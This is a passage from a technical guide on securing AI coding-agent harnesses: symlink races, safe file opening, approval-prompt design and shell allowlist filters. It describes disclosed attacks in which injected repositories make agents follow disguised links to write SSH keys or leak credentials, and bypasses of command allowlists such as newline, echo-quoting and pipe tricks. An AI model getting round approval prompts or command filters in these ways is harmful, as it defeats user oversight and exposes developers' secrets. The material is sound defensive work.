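Ravia's team reported the link flaw to Cursor on 19 February 2026, together with CVE-2026-50548, a flaw in how the sandbox chose its writable directories. Four days later Cursor rejected both reports because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. That threat model was too narrow for a product that reads web pages and bug reports. Cursor's security team reopened the reports after an appeal, and version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws. The link flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10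 in the official record, while Ravia rates it 9.8. When the record appeared in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

### A race between two processes

Suppose Ana's harness now resolves missing files correctly and refuses on every other error. It still checks the path and accesses it in two separate operations, and another process can act between them. In this timeline, the agent starts a background command, then asks the file tool to write `build/out.txt`. At first, `build` is an ordinary directory.

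| Time | Harness | Background command | `project/build` is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | canonicalises the path and gets `/home/ana/project/build/out.txt` | waits | a directory |
| 2 | finds the result inside the workspace and approves it | waits | a directory |
| 3 | prepares the write | renames `build` and puts a link to `/home/ana/private` in its place | a link |
| 4 | opens `/home/ana/project/build/out.txt` | waits | a link |
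| 5 | writes to `/home/ana/private/out.txt` | waits | a link |

The harness opened the path it had approved, and that path was canonical when the harness computed it. But a canonical path is only text, and the kernel resolves it again from the beginning at time 4. Neil gives the same sequence in Go code, and a version that needs no symbolic link. In that version, someone moves a directory while the kernel is following a path through it, so a later ".." can lead to a different parent from the one the check found.

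Most coding agents can leave a command running in the background, because developers need test servers and build tools that watch for changes. A background command can repeatedly swap a directory and a link while the agent keeps calling the file tool. The agent couldn't make this switch if the harness ran one tool call at a time and waited for every process to finish. If the harness checks the path and then waits for Ana to approve the write, the gap between the check and the write lasts at least as long as she takes to answer.

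An attacker whose commands already run with all of Ana's privileges gains nothing from the race, since the background command could write to `/home/ana/private` directly. The race matters when the harness confines the shell tool more tightly than the file tools, as Claude Code does when its sandbox is on. A confined command can then still create links in the workspace, and the unconfined file tool may follow them.

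An attacker has a reason to attempt the race only if the harness resolves links correctly. Otherwise, a link planted in advance, such as `notes.txt`, is enough. Developers should therefore fix link resolution first.

Agent harnesses have had this flaw too. GitLab's *GHSA-7xmq-g46g-f8pv* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could validate a media file's path and read the file in a later step. Someone who changed a link's target between the two steps could make OpenClaw read a file outside the sandbox's root.

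### The same flaw in `docker cp`

Docker's `docker cp` command copies files between a container and the host. The Docker daemon, a background service, does the copying and normally runs as root, which gives it full control of the host. It has to resolve a path from the container as the container would, so that a link to `/` leads to the container's root directory and not the host's.

Docker had a function that resolved every link within the container's files and returned a safe path. Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2018-15664*, disclosed that Docker opened this path only later. In the meantime, a process in the container could replace a directory with a link. The daemon would then follow the link on the host, letting the attacker read and write any file there. In Red Hat's record of the flaw, *Bug 1714722 (CVE-2018-15664)* (Pardo, 2019), a developer comments that the function guaranteed only that the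 path was inside the container at the time of the call.

Sarai wrote a program that repeatedly swapped an empty directory with a link to `/`, while a script on the host kept copying a file through that path. In ten seconds, 2 attempts returned the host's file and 334 returned the container's, a success rate of about 0.6%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 116 attempts, or 3.5 seconds. Red Hat's tester measured a rate of about 1%. Sarai called his script "quite dumb" and expected better timing to raise the rate.

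Writing files was easier for the attacker than reading them. As a precaution, Docker changed its root directory to the parent of the destination before unpacking the copied files, but the attacker controlled that parent. Once Docker had entered the wrong directory, the rest of the attack was certain to succeed. Using the container's own root would have prevented this.

Another Docker developer had raised the possibility of such an attack before, but the developers thought the gap was too short to exploit. A short gap makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but a program can try many times. The 0.6% figure doesn't apply directly to a coding agent, because someone has to make the harness repeat its side of the race. An injected agent could request the same write a hundred times, but each request takes a model call, and the repetition would be easy to notice in a log.

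The flaw has since come back in other parts of the copying code. Docker's *CVE-2026-41568* describes a gap between resolving a path and creating a directory or file there, which let a container create empty files anywhere on the host. Docker's *CVE-2026-42306* describes a gap one step later, before the daemon attaches a volume (a storage area shared with the container). A link swapped in during that gap could make the daemon attach the volume over a host directory and possibly overwrite files there. Both attacks require an operator to copy files into a running container that has a volume. GCVE lists Docker Engine 29.5.1 as the version that fixes the volume flaw.

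### Opening from a directory handle

A program can close the gap by having the kernel apply the limit while it opens the file. For this, the harness needs a handle (a file descriptor in Unix), which is a number the kernel gives a process when it opens a file or directory. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* states that a handle keeps referring to the same file even if someone later removes the path or points it elsewhere. The harness can open a handle to the workspace when the session starts, then use `openat` to open files relative to it.

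`openat` alone does not keep a path inside the directory, because by default it accepts absolute paths and follows ".." and symbolic links out of the directory. Programmers often add the flag `O_NOFOLLOW`, which makes the call fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link, but the kernel still follows links in earlier components. In the timeline above, the swapped link was `build` and the last component was `out.txt`, so `O_NOFOLLOW` would not have stopped the write.

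After finding the Docker flaw, Sarai worked on kernel changes for resolving paths safely, and Linux 5.6 added the result as `openat2`. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes flags that apply to every component:

- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step of the resolution leaves the directory behind the handle. It also rejects every absolute link, even one that leads back into that directory.
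- `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the directory as the root of the file system for this one call. An absolute link starts from there, and ".." at the top stays at the top.
- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` rejects every symbolic link in the path.

The table compares these flags with `O_NOFOLLOW` on four paths in Ana's workspace. For this comparison, the workspace has two more links. `lib` points to the relative path `src/lib`, and `latest` points to the absolute path `/home/ana/project/logs`.

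| Requested path | `O_NOFOLLOW` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` (link to `keys.txt`) | refuses | refuses | refuses | finds nothing |
| `shared/guide.txt` (in `team/docs`) | opens (wrong) | refuses | refuses | finds nothing |
| `lib/util.py` (in the workspace) | opens | refuses | opens | opens |
| `latest/run.log` (in the workspace) | opens | refuses | refuses | finds nothing |

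In three cases, a lookup with `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` finds no file because the flag treats absolute links as relative to the chosen root directory, as `filepath-securejoin` does. This behaviour suits Docker's problem better than Ana's. Sarai maintains `filepath-securejoin`, which now uses the flag on Linux 5.6 or later. The library's newer functions return an open file instead of a path, so the caller doesn't have to open the path a second time.

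If another process moves directories while the kernel is resolving a path, the kernel can't always determine whether a ".." component led outside the allowed directory. In that case, `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` or `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` returns an error, and the program may try again. Both flags also block magic links, which are link-like entries in `/proc` that can lead out of a container. According to the Linux man-pages, this may change, so programs should block magic links explicitly with `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS`.

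### A safe write

Used alone, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` would break projects that contain links, and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would reject `latest`, which is harmless. The harness can avoid both problems by canonicalising the path first and then opening the result with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`. A canonical path shouldn't contain links, so if the kernel finds one, something has changed since the check.

```
at the start of the session, before the agent runs anything:
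    root   = canonicalise("/home/ana/project")
    handle = open root as a directory

safe_write(path, contents):              # path is absolute
    target = canonicalise(path)          # with the rule for missing files
    if that failed, or target is not below root:
        refuse
    rest = the components of target after root, joined by "/"
    f = openat2(handle, rest,
            flags   = O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_NONBLOCK,
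            mode    = read and write for the owner,
            resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS)
    if that failed:
        refuse
    if f is not an ordinary file:
        close f and refuse
    cut f to length zero
    write contents to f
    close f
```

In the timeline, the kernel would now find a link at `build` at time 4 and return an error. If the background command makes the switch after the kernel opens the file, the handle still refers to the original file in the workspace.

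The function empties the file in a separate step because the flag that empties it on opening would destroy the contents before the harness could inspect the handle. Before emptying it, the harness can also compare the open file's identity with those of files under a deny rule, or check how many names it has. These checks leave no gap because they apply to the file that is already open. `O_NONBLOCK` keeps the harness from hanging if the path is a named pipe, an entry that two programs use to exchange data.

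If there are several allowed roots, the harness keeps a handle for each and uses the one whose root contains the canonical path. `openat2` doesn't create missing parent directories, so the harness has to open the deepest existing directory under the same restrictions, create the next directory relative to that handle, open it the same way, and repeat until all the parents exist.

macOS doesn't have `openat2`, and neither do Linux kernels before 5.6. If a harness falls back to calling ordinary `open` on the checked path, it recreates the race. It can instead open one component at a time, each relative to the handle of the directory before it and each with `O_NOFOLLOW`. That flag applies only to the last component of a path, so opening each component separately makes it cover them all. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent of `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. It replaced an earlier flag that, according to Linux man-pages,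 had a bug that made it effectively insecure.

### Go's `Root` and its gaps

Few programmers should have to write such code themselves. Go's `Root` type, available since version 1.24, holds a handle to a directory and on Unix opens files below it with the `openat` family of calls. Docker used it to fix the flaw that let containers create empty files, so a link swapped in after Docker resolves the path can no longer cause the new file to be created outside the container's directory.

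According to the source code documentation from Go (2024), `Root` rejects absolute links, so it would refuse `latest`, as `RESOLVE_BENEATH` does. `Root` allows access to device files and to special files in `/proc`. It follows at most 8 links in one path, compared with the kernel's 40.

The protection `Root` provides varies by platform. On Windows, an open `Root` also prevents anyone from renaming or deleting its directory. On WASI, a standard interface between WebAssembly programs and the host system, the protection depends on the WASI implementation. Plan 9 has no symbolic links, so `Root` only cleans the text of the path. When Go code runs as JavaScript, it uses the file functions of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Neil explains that these functions don't include the `openat` family, so `Root` is still vulnerable to races there.

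`Root` has had flaws on Unix as well. When a path ends in a slash, the kernel follows a link even if `O_NOFOLLOW` is set, because the slash means that the path must lead to a directory. `Root`'s developers had assumed that `O_NOFOLLOW` would prevent this. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), published in July, states that such a path could therefore open a location outside the root. The attack, CVE-2026-39822, required only a link planted in the directory, not a race. According to Go's description of the commit that fixed it, the flaw gave direct access only to outside directories. An attacker might still have reached files by first moving an outside directory into the root.

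Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* lists Go 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 as the fixed versions and offers no other remedy. Go compiles its standard library into each program, so updating Go on Ana's laptop wouldn't fix a harness that its vendor had compiled with an older version.

A smaller flaw affected changes to file permissions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32282*, the Linux system call that `Root` used to change permissions silently ignored the flag for not following links. `Root` checked the target first, so an attacker had to swap in a link between the check and the change. Go fixed this in versions 1.25.9 and 1.26.2. A separate change to Go's *os* package closed a race in directory listings that could reveal the properties of files outside the root. These flaws are not a reason to prefer a hand-written check, because a harness developer would have to know the same details about trailing slashes and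 ignored flags, and would have fewer people looking for mistakes.

The Node.js gap probably matters most for agents, because many harnesses, such as OpenClaw, are distributed as Node packages. These harnesses can hand file access to a small helper program written in Go or another language that offers these calls. Without a helper, a harness can open the file first, get the handle's actual location from the kernel (under `/proc/self/fd` on Linux), and check that location before reading or writing. This works for reading and for changing existing files, but if the open call creates a file in the wrong place, the check happens too late to prevent it.

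## What should an approval prompt show when the file is a link?

When a path leads outside the workspace, many harnesses ask the user for approval instead of refusing access. The user decides based on what the prompt shows. Suppose Ana's agent wants to edit `notes.txt`, which is a link to `/home/ana/keys.txt`. If the prompt names only `notes.txt`, Ana will probably approve the edit, and the agent will change her file of access tokens.

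### Six assistants and one disguised link

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes a test of six coding assistants on this problem. The researchers built a repository in which `project_settings.json` looked like a settings file but was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory. In one version, the target was the list of keys that can log in to the user's account through SSH, a remote-access protocol. The repository's README contained an instruction to add a line to the settings file, and that line was the attacker's key. A developer only had to tell the agent to follow the README.

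The attacker could then log in without a password, though The Hacker News notes that this requires an SSH service the attacker can reach. A second version of the test avoided that requirement by targeting the Zsh startup file, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

All six assistants followed the link. They differed in what they displayed and when they wrote.

| Assistant | What the user saw | When it wrote | Vendor's response |
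|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | a prompt with the link's name | after approval | rejected the report; current versions warn |
| Cursor | a proposed change under the link's name | after approval | fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | a prompt with the link's name | after approval | fixed on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer | an Undo button | before the user could decide | fixed on 27 May (CVE-2026-12958) |
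| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | before the user could decide | acknowledged the report |
| Augment | no prompt | without asking | acknowledged the report |

In Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf, the buttons could only undo a write that had already happened. An attacker's key works as soon as it is in the file, so even a careful user would have been too late. Augment also read files through links without asking. When the researchers asked it about Amazon cloud keys in the project, it followed a link named `config.json` and repeated in the chat a credential planted outside the workspace.

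In several tests, the model's reasoning identified the link's target. Claude Code's reasoning described the file as a symbolic link to Claude's own settings, but the user was asked only whether to edit `project_settings.json`. According to The Hacker News, these agents request approval for the path they receive, not the path where the write lands. The user therefore doesn't see the target, even when the model has identified it. Having the model write the warning wouldn't be a good fix, because a prompt injection could make it leave the warning out.

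The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Forkast lists 1.19.6 as the fixed version of Antigravity, but Wiz's own listing seems to show it as affected, so installing the current version is safer. Augment and Windsurf were both unpatched when Wiz published, about five months after its first report to Augment and four months after its report to Cognition, which makes Windsurf. Neither company appears to have announced a fix since, though either may have shipped one quietly. Without confirmation, The Hacker News's advice not to use these two assistants on untrusted repositories still seems right.

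### Did the user consent?

Anthropic closed Wiz's report as "Informative" a day after receiving it and did not treat it as a vulnerability. It argued that the user had decided to trust the directory, which Claude Code asks about before a session starts, and had then approved the edit in Wiz's test. The argument has a reasonable point, because a developer who trusts a repository will often run its build scripts and tests, and a malicious author could put an attack in those without using a link.

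Wiz argued that a user who approves a change to `project_settings.json` hasn't approved a change to a login file. Its researchers did not claim to settle how far a tool should protect people from deceptive repositories, but noted that AWS, Google and Cursor had all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. This supports Wiz's position less than it seems to, because Amazon's assistant wrote before asking, which is a fault whichever view one takes of that question, and Cursor had at first rejected the related reports from Ravia's team.

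Wiz has the better argument about the prompt itself. Running a repository's code is a separate choice from letting an agent edit one of its files, and a cautious developer may allow the edit without running the code. If trusting the directory had already approved every edit, the harness would not need to prompt for this one.

The two sides also disagree about dates. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had shipped a link warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code and does not explain why its test showed no warning. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn before writes to sensitive files.

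Adversa AI, a security company that reported a similar attack in May, gives a third account. In its attack, the user approved what looked like an ordinary file copy, but the copy planted malicious settings for the agent. Adversa said that Anthropic rejected its finding and quietly strengthened the command-line tool some weeks later, according to the Korean news report *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송태섭, 2026). All three accounts could be true if the February warning covered only some cases and later versions covered more, but this is a guess.

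According to the same news report, which relies on two security outlets, a researcher claimed that Claude Code's VS Code extension still had the problem in version 2.1.322, in November. The agent asked to write `test.txt` in `./helpdocs`, and the prompt did not show that `helpdocs` was a link to a location outside the workspace. The command-line tool now shows the real target. Anthropic reportedly replied that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that its details were not part of the security control. If that summary is accurate, the position is hard to defend, because users need reliable details to decide whether to approve a request.

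The researcher also described how a link could enter a directory that the user had good reason to trust. An attacker who takes over a colleague's account can commit a link to a shared repository, and the others receive it when they next synchronise their copies. Ana may have trusted the directory months before the link arrives. In some permission modes the extension can also rename workspace files without asking, so an agent could rename a link Ana knows about so that she no longer recognises it as one.

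Anthropic does accept some reports about links. GCVE's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* reproduces its advisory for a flaw in which Claude Code's file tool followed a link and wrote outside the workspace without a prompt. The sandboxed command and the file tool could do this only in combination. Anthropic has also changed a prompt's wording after a vulnerability report. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes a new dialog that stated explicitly that a project's configuration could run commands. The researchers expected it to make users much harder to deceive.

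### A file sent before the first tool call

A link can expose a file before the agent makes any tool call. When a session starts, Claude Code reads a project instruction file named `CLAUDE.md`, which can import other files. Tego AI (2026), a security company, announced on 24 July that a repository could point such an import at a symbolic link. Claude Code followed the link and included the contents of a file outside the repository in its first request to the model. Because the model had not yet made a tool call, the tool permission rules had nothing to check.

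Claude Code has a prompt for this situation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first time a project imports files from outside, a dialog lists them, and the imports stay disabled if the user declines. Tego found that the dialog did not appear because the check used the link's name, which was inside the project. Anthropic had already corrected this error for its deny rules, but not for the code that loads instructions at startup.

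By default, the request goes to the company that runs the model, so a secret leaves the machine but doesn't reach the repository's author. The announcement's headline claim that the flaw sends files to attackers therefore needs qualifying. Tego adds that a settings file in the repository can redirect the requests to a server the author chooses, a behaviour that was already known. An author who combined the flaw with such a settings file would receive the secret. The attacker also has to know the target's path in advance, which is easier on automated build machines and in standard containers than on a personal laptop.

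Anthropic closed this report as "Informative" too, reasoning that trusting a folder already gives the project broad access to read, edit and execute. Tego agreed that Anthropic had applied its rule consistently but objected to the rule itself. Tego's head of research, Tomer Niv, argued that the user decides before seeing anything the repository does, and that one click doesn't let the user distinguish between running a project's code and sending away a private key. Tego adds that in many setups the project inherits trust from a parent directory, so the user is never asked about that repository. The separate import dialog also counts against Anthropic's answer. It exists because trusting a folder was not meant to decide whether outside files could be imported.

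Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both cited directory trust when they declined reports from another company, Forever Security, about files that could read the rest of the disk. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic has since reduced what a trusted project can do. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026), Claude Code now ignores a project setting that would skip permission prompts and starts in manual mode instead.

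### A prompt for `notes.txt`

Wiz recommends that a harness resolve links before it displays a prompt, warn when the result is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user approves. For Ana's file, the prompt could look like this:

```
Change a file OUTSIDE your project?

  Agent asked for:   notes.txt (symbolic link)
  File to change:    /home/ana/keys.txt
  Change:            1 line added, 0 lines removed
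```

Both names are useful because Ana recognises `notes.txt` from the task she gave the agent, but `/home/ana/keys.txt` is the file she has to decide about. If the path is too long for the window, the harness should shorten the middle and keep the beginning and the file name. It should also print unusual characters as visible codes, because Unix file names can contain line breaks, which could otherwise add a false line to the prompt.

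The warning should appear only when the target is outside every allowed root. If the link `lib` leads to `src/lib` in the same project, the prompt should show the real path without a warning. Otherwise, a project that uses pnpm, with its many internal links, would trigger constant warnings and Ana would stop reading them. For files that the agent should never change, such as the list of SSH keys, it is better to refuse the change than to ask for approval.

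Writing a change before approval lets the developer run the program with it before deciding whether to keep it. A harness could offer this for ordinary source files in the workspace, but it shouldn't for a link target outside the workspace, where undoing the change may be too late to prevent harm.

Finally, the harness has to write to the file it displayed. The `safe_write` function given earlier resolves the path itself, so calling it after Ana answers would be a mistake. A background command could redirect a link from one workspace file to another while she reads. The new target would pass the check for the allowed root, although she had approved a change to a different file. The harness should therefore keep the resolved path from the prompt:

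```
ask_and_write(path, contents):
    target = canonicalise(path)          # with the rule for missing files
    if that failed, or a deny rule covers target:
        refuse
    old = the identity of target's directory, and
          the identity and contents of target, if it exists
    show path, target and the change from old to contents,
         with a warning if target is outside every allowed root
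    if the user declines:
        refuse
    f = open target, allowing no links in any component
    if that failed:
        refuse
    if anything recorded in old has changed:
        close f and ask again
    write contents to f
```

The comparison with `old` detects changes that involve no link, such as another program replacing one directory with another. It also protects Ana's edits, because if she changes the file while the prompt is open, the change she was shown no longer fits the file. If the file didn't exist, the harness should open it in a mode that fails if something has since appeared at that path.

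In *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, Jha describes a failure of this last rule in Claude Code on macOS. A malicious repository's process stayed inside the shell sandbox but changed a parent directory, which made the unsandboxed edit tool overwrite a file that the sandbox had denied to the process. Claude Code showed no prompt for a write outside the workspace, and the logs recorded no refusal.

### Users who approve everything

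An accurate prompt doesn't help if Ana presses Enter without reading it, or if she has turned on automatic approval and never sees it. Zhong and colleagues linked 31 of their 290 reports to uninformative prompts and 80 to automatic approval, which suggests that better wording would address the smaller of the two problems. Maor Dokhanian, who worked on the Wiz research, noted in IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* that some developers give their tools full permission to change any file on the system.

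Approvals can also carry over to later sessions, as they do when a user chooses Claude Code's "don't ask again" option and it saves a rule. menow.fr's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file where Claude Code stores such rules for commands, though the count doesn't measure how many users had read what they approved. If a harness saves approvals for file edits, it should save the canonical path and compare it with the resolved target each time. Otherwise, a rule saved under the name `notes.txt` would still apply if that link were later changed to point to another file.

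Even attentive users make mistakes, and an attacker can try the same repository on many people. If a thousand developers open it and nine in ten notice the warning, about a hundred still approve the write. A harness can lower that number by asking less often about harmless edits and by never automatically approving writes outside the workspace. It can also require a more deliberate action than pressing Enter to approve those writes. In Forever's test of Cursor, pressing Enter once approved an attacker's command, which a web page had hidden behind a button labelled "Start setup".

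## What does rejecting shell metacharacters prevent?

A harness can ask the user less often if it approves some shell commands itself, as Ana's does with an allowlist of `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `git`. To apply the list, the harness has to work out which programs a command line will start, and shell metacharacters make that hard. Rejecting them prevents a line that begins with an approved command from also running other commands or overwriting files. It doesn't limit what the approved command can do by itself.

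### What a shell does to one line

Most shells on Linux and macOS follow the POSIX standard and add features of their own. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024) describes the steps a shell takes between reading a line and starting a program. Suppose the agent sends the line below, and the variable `DOC` holds the text `my plan.txt`.

```
cat "$DOC" *.md > all.txt
```

The shell first splits the line into words and operators. Here `>` is an operator and the rest are words. The shell then groups these into commands. This line has one command, but a `;` or `|` would have made it two. A semicolon inside quotes is part of a word, so it doesn't end a command.

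Next, the shell expands the words. It replaces `$DOC` with `my plan.txt`. Without the double quotes, it would split the value at the space and give `cat` two file names. It replaces `*.md` with the names of matching files, say `guide.md` and `todo.md`, and then removes the quotes. A word can also contain a command substitution, a command written inside `$(...)` or between backticks. The shell runs that command during this stage and puts its output into the line.

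The shell then handles redirection by opening `all.txt`, emptying it, and setting it as the output for `cat`. After that, it starts `cat` with the argument vector `cat`, `my plan.txt`, `guide.md`, `todo.md`. These arguments contain no dollar sign, asterisk, `>` or `all.txt`, so a rule about the arguments of `cat` would miss the write to `all.txt`.

The shell separates commands before it expands variables, so if `DOC` contained a semicolon, `cat` would look for a file with a semicolon in its name. If the harness instead pasted the same text into the line without quotes, the semicolon would end the command.

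### What each character would let `cat` do

Suppose Ana's harness approves every line that begins with `cat`. The table shows what each group of characters would add.

| Characters | What the shell does | What a line beginning with `cat` could then do |
|---|---|---|
| `;` `&` `&&` `\|\|` | ends one command and begins another | run any second program |
| `\|` | sends one program's output to another | pass a file's contents to a program that uploads them |
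| newline | ends a command, as `;` does | run a second program from the next line |
| `<` `>` | connects a file to a program's input or output | overwrite any file that Ana can change |
| `$` | inserts a variable's value or a command's output | print a secret held in a variable, or run another program first |
| backtick | inserts a command's output | run another program first |
| `(` `)` | groups commands or defines a function | give the name `cat` a new meaning |
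| `{` `}` | groups commands; in many shells, also builds several words from one | run a group of commands, or assemble a path from pieces |
| `*` `?` `[` `]` | inserts the names of matching files | read files that the line doesn't name |
| `~` | inserts the path of a home directory | read files outside the workspace |

Quotes and backslashes control whether the shell treats other characters as special, though they don't start commands themselves. They can also break up a word, so that a filter searching the text for a forbidden name doesn't find it.

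The characters in the last two rows only change which files `cat` reads. Since `cat` can read `/home/ana/keys.txt` by its full path, refusing `~` achieves little unless the filter also checks the paths in the arguments. If it does, refusing `~` is important because a path check that treats `~/keys.txt` as plain text will look for a directory named `~` inside the workspace and approve the path. The shell will then open the file in Ana's home directory.

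### Approving a line by its first word

A filter that tests only the first word of a command can let through anything that follows it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54377* (2025) describes this mistake in Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside an editor. Up to version 3.23.18, Roo Code didn't check commands for line breaks, and its filter could check only the first line or word. An attacker could put an approved command on the first line and any other command on the second. Version 3.23.19 fixed the flaw.

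A stricter filter looks at the characters before it looks at the first word:

```
decide(line):
    if line contains anything except letters, digits,
       spaces and the characters . _ / -
        ask the user
    words = line split at spaces
    if words[0] is on the allowlist:
        run the line
    else:
        ask the user
```

A line that passes the first test contains nothing for the shell to expand, no redirection and no second command. The shell only splits the line at spaces, so it gets the same words as the harness and runs the command that the harness tested.

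Even if a command contains no metacharacters, the shell may not run the intended `cat`. An alias or function may use that name, or the shell may find a different `cat` in a directory it searches first. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced* describes a partial remedy, which requires programs that the agent treats as safe by default to come from `/bin` or `/usr/bin` unless the user adds other directories.

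The pseudocode lists the characters it permits. Many filters instead list the characters they refuse, so any character the programmers forgot gets through. Beber's analysis of an early version of Claude Code, on the same page as Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* about his findings, shows 74 text patterns for commands that could run without approval. Most refused only six characters: the two angle brackets, the two parentheses, the dollar sign and the backtick. Chester (2025) found in *An Evening with Claude (Code)* that by version 2.0.25 the usual pattern refused thirteen, as Anthropic had added the semicolon, pipe, ampersand, two braces and two line-break characters.

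The short list doesn't prove that a semicolon would have got through the early version, since Claude Code may have applied other checks. But lists of refused characters tend to grow this way, one report at a time. Refusing only a particular sequence of characters is even weaker. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, RyotaK (2026) used variable expansion alone to get past a block on the opening of a command substitution, as part of CVE-2025-66032.

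### Text for `echo` that ran as a command

Beber also found CVE-2025-54795, in which Claude Code ran a command hidden in the text passed to `echo`. This command prints its arguments, and Claude Code allowed it without asking the user. Beber wrote an argument that closed the quoted text early, added another command, and then resumed with `echo` so that the line looked ordinary. Claude Code treated the whole line as one approved `echo` and ran it without a prompt. In his demonstration, the hidden command opened Calculator on a Mac.

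The command parser wrongly treated everything after `echo` as text to print. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) describes the cause only as an error in command parsing, and adds that a reliable attack required a way to get untrusted content into the model's context. Version 1.0.20 fixed the flaw. According to Cymulate, its severity score is 8.7 out of 10, and the method worked with any command on the allowlist.

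An injected command running with Ana's ordinary privileges can already read her access tokens and send them elsewhere. Beber understates this risk by presenting the flaw mainly as a way to gain higher privileges, which works only if Claude Code is running with those privileges.

Anthropic later added a different kind of check. Version 2.0.25 didn't run a command that matched an approved pattern when Chester added a semicolon and a second command. That version also sent some commands to a second model, Haiku, with instructions to name the command's approved prefix or report an injection. The examples in those instructions include a line break followed by a second command. A model may recognise a trick that no programmer thought to list, but it can also miss one, and the attacker writes part of its input. Chester concluded that text patterns can't catch every command injection.

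### Four ways to test a line

Instead of refusing every metacharacter, a harness can split a chain into its commands and test each one, parse the line into a syntax tree, or start programs without a shell. These designs differ in how much ordinary work they interrupt. In the table, "asks" means the harness doesn't approve the line automatically. The splitter refuses redirection but allows wildcards, and the parser accepts only plain words joined by operators.

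| Line | Refuse metacharacters | Split the chain | Parse into a tree | Argument vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git log \| grep fix` | asks | runs | runs | fails, because `git` receives the bar and everything after it |
| `grep -E "TODO\|FIXME" main.py` | asks | runs, if the splitter respects quotes | runs | runs |
| `cat *.md` | asks | runs | asks | fails, because no file is named `*.md` |
| `cat plan.md > copy.md` | asks | asks | asks | fails, because `cat` looks for a file named `>` |

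**Refusing every metacharacter** is the easiest design to get right. OpenClaw's companion app for macOS doesn't treat a command line as allowlisted if its raw text contains a chaining, redirection or expansion character, unless the user has allowlisted the shell itself. The rule applies even inside quotes, so a search for `TODO|FIXME` needs approval although the bar is only part of the search pattern. *Allow List fails to auto-approve commands with complex quoted arguments (PowerShell)*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes this effect on a user, whose allowlisted commands ran without approval when their arguments were simple, but not when quoted arguments contained parentheses, commas or percent signs.

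Exempting quoted text is reasonable, but single and double quotes work differently. In a POSIX shell, single quotes make every character literal until the next single quote, while the dollar sign and backtick keep their special meaning inside double quotes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28470* (2026), OpenClaw's allowlist accepted command substitutions inside double quotes before version 2026.2.2, so an attacker could run any command from within an approved one. OpenClaw now refuses substitutions there and instructs users in its documentation to put such text in single quotes.

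**Splitting a chain** and checking each command lets `git log | grep fix` run, because both programs are on Ana's list. Outside the macOS app, OpenClaw allows a chain if every part satisfies the allowlist, and refuses redirection. The code editor Zed also tests each part, as its *Tool permissions* explains. The splitter has to find every place where the shell would begin a new command, and Roo Code's didn't. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* reports that Roo Code's list of operators lacked a Bash pipe operator that also carries error messages. Roo Code therefore treated two commands as a single approved one, even if the user had explicitly denied the second.

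Roo Code also misidentified comments. In a POSIX shell, `#` begins a comment only at the start of a word. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* describes a line in which an approved word ran straight into a `#`, followed by a separator and a denied command. Roo Code's parser apparently discarded the rest of the line as a comment, while Bash ran the denied command.

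Even if a filter splits a chained command correctly, it can make a mistake by checking each part separately. If Ana added `cd` to her list, `cd .. && cat keys.txt` would consist of two approved commands. A filter that resolved `keys.txt` against the original working directory would wrongly treat the file as inside the workspace. The filter has to resolve later paths against the new directory, or reject chains that change directory.

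**A syntax tree** represents the line's grammar, so a filter can distinguish a bar in a search pattern from a bar that joins two commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex uses one to split a line only if the line consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then tests each command separately and applies the strictest result to the whole line. If the line contains a redirection, substitution, variable, wildcard or loop, Codex treats it as one call to the shell with the full text as an argument. Ana's rule for `cat` doesn't match such a call. The remaining risk is that a user tired of prompts approves the shell call itself, which would cover any script. These rules decide what may run outside Codex's sandbox, so a line that matches no rule can still run inside it.

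Claude Code seems to have moved to a similar design. finisky's blog post *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection*, which analyses the product's source code, describes a parser that has a list of the grammatical structures it understands and blocks anything else as too complex. A new Bash feature therefore leads to an extra prompt rather than a security gap. The post also points out that the parser is Tree-sitter, a general tool working from a Bash grammar, and not Bash itself, so an attacker can look for lines that the two parse differently.

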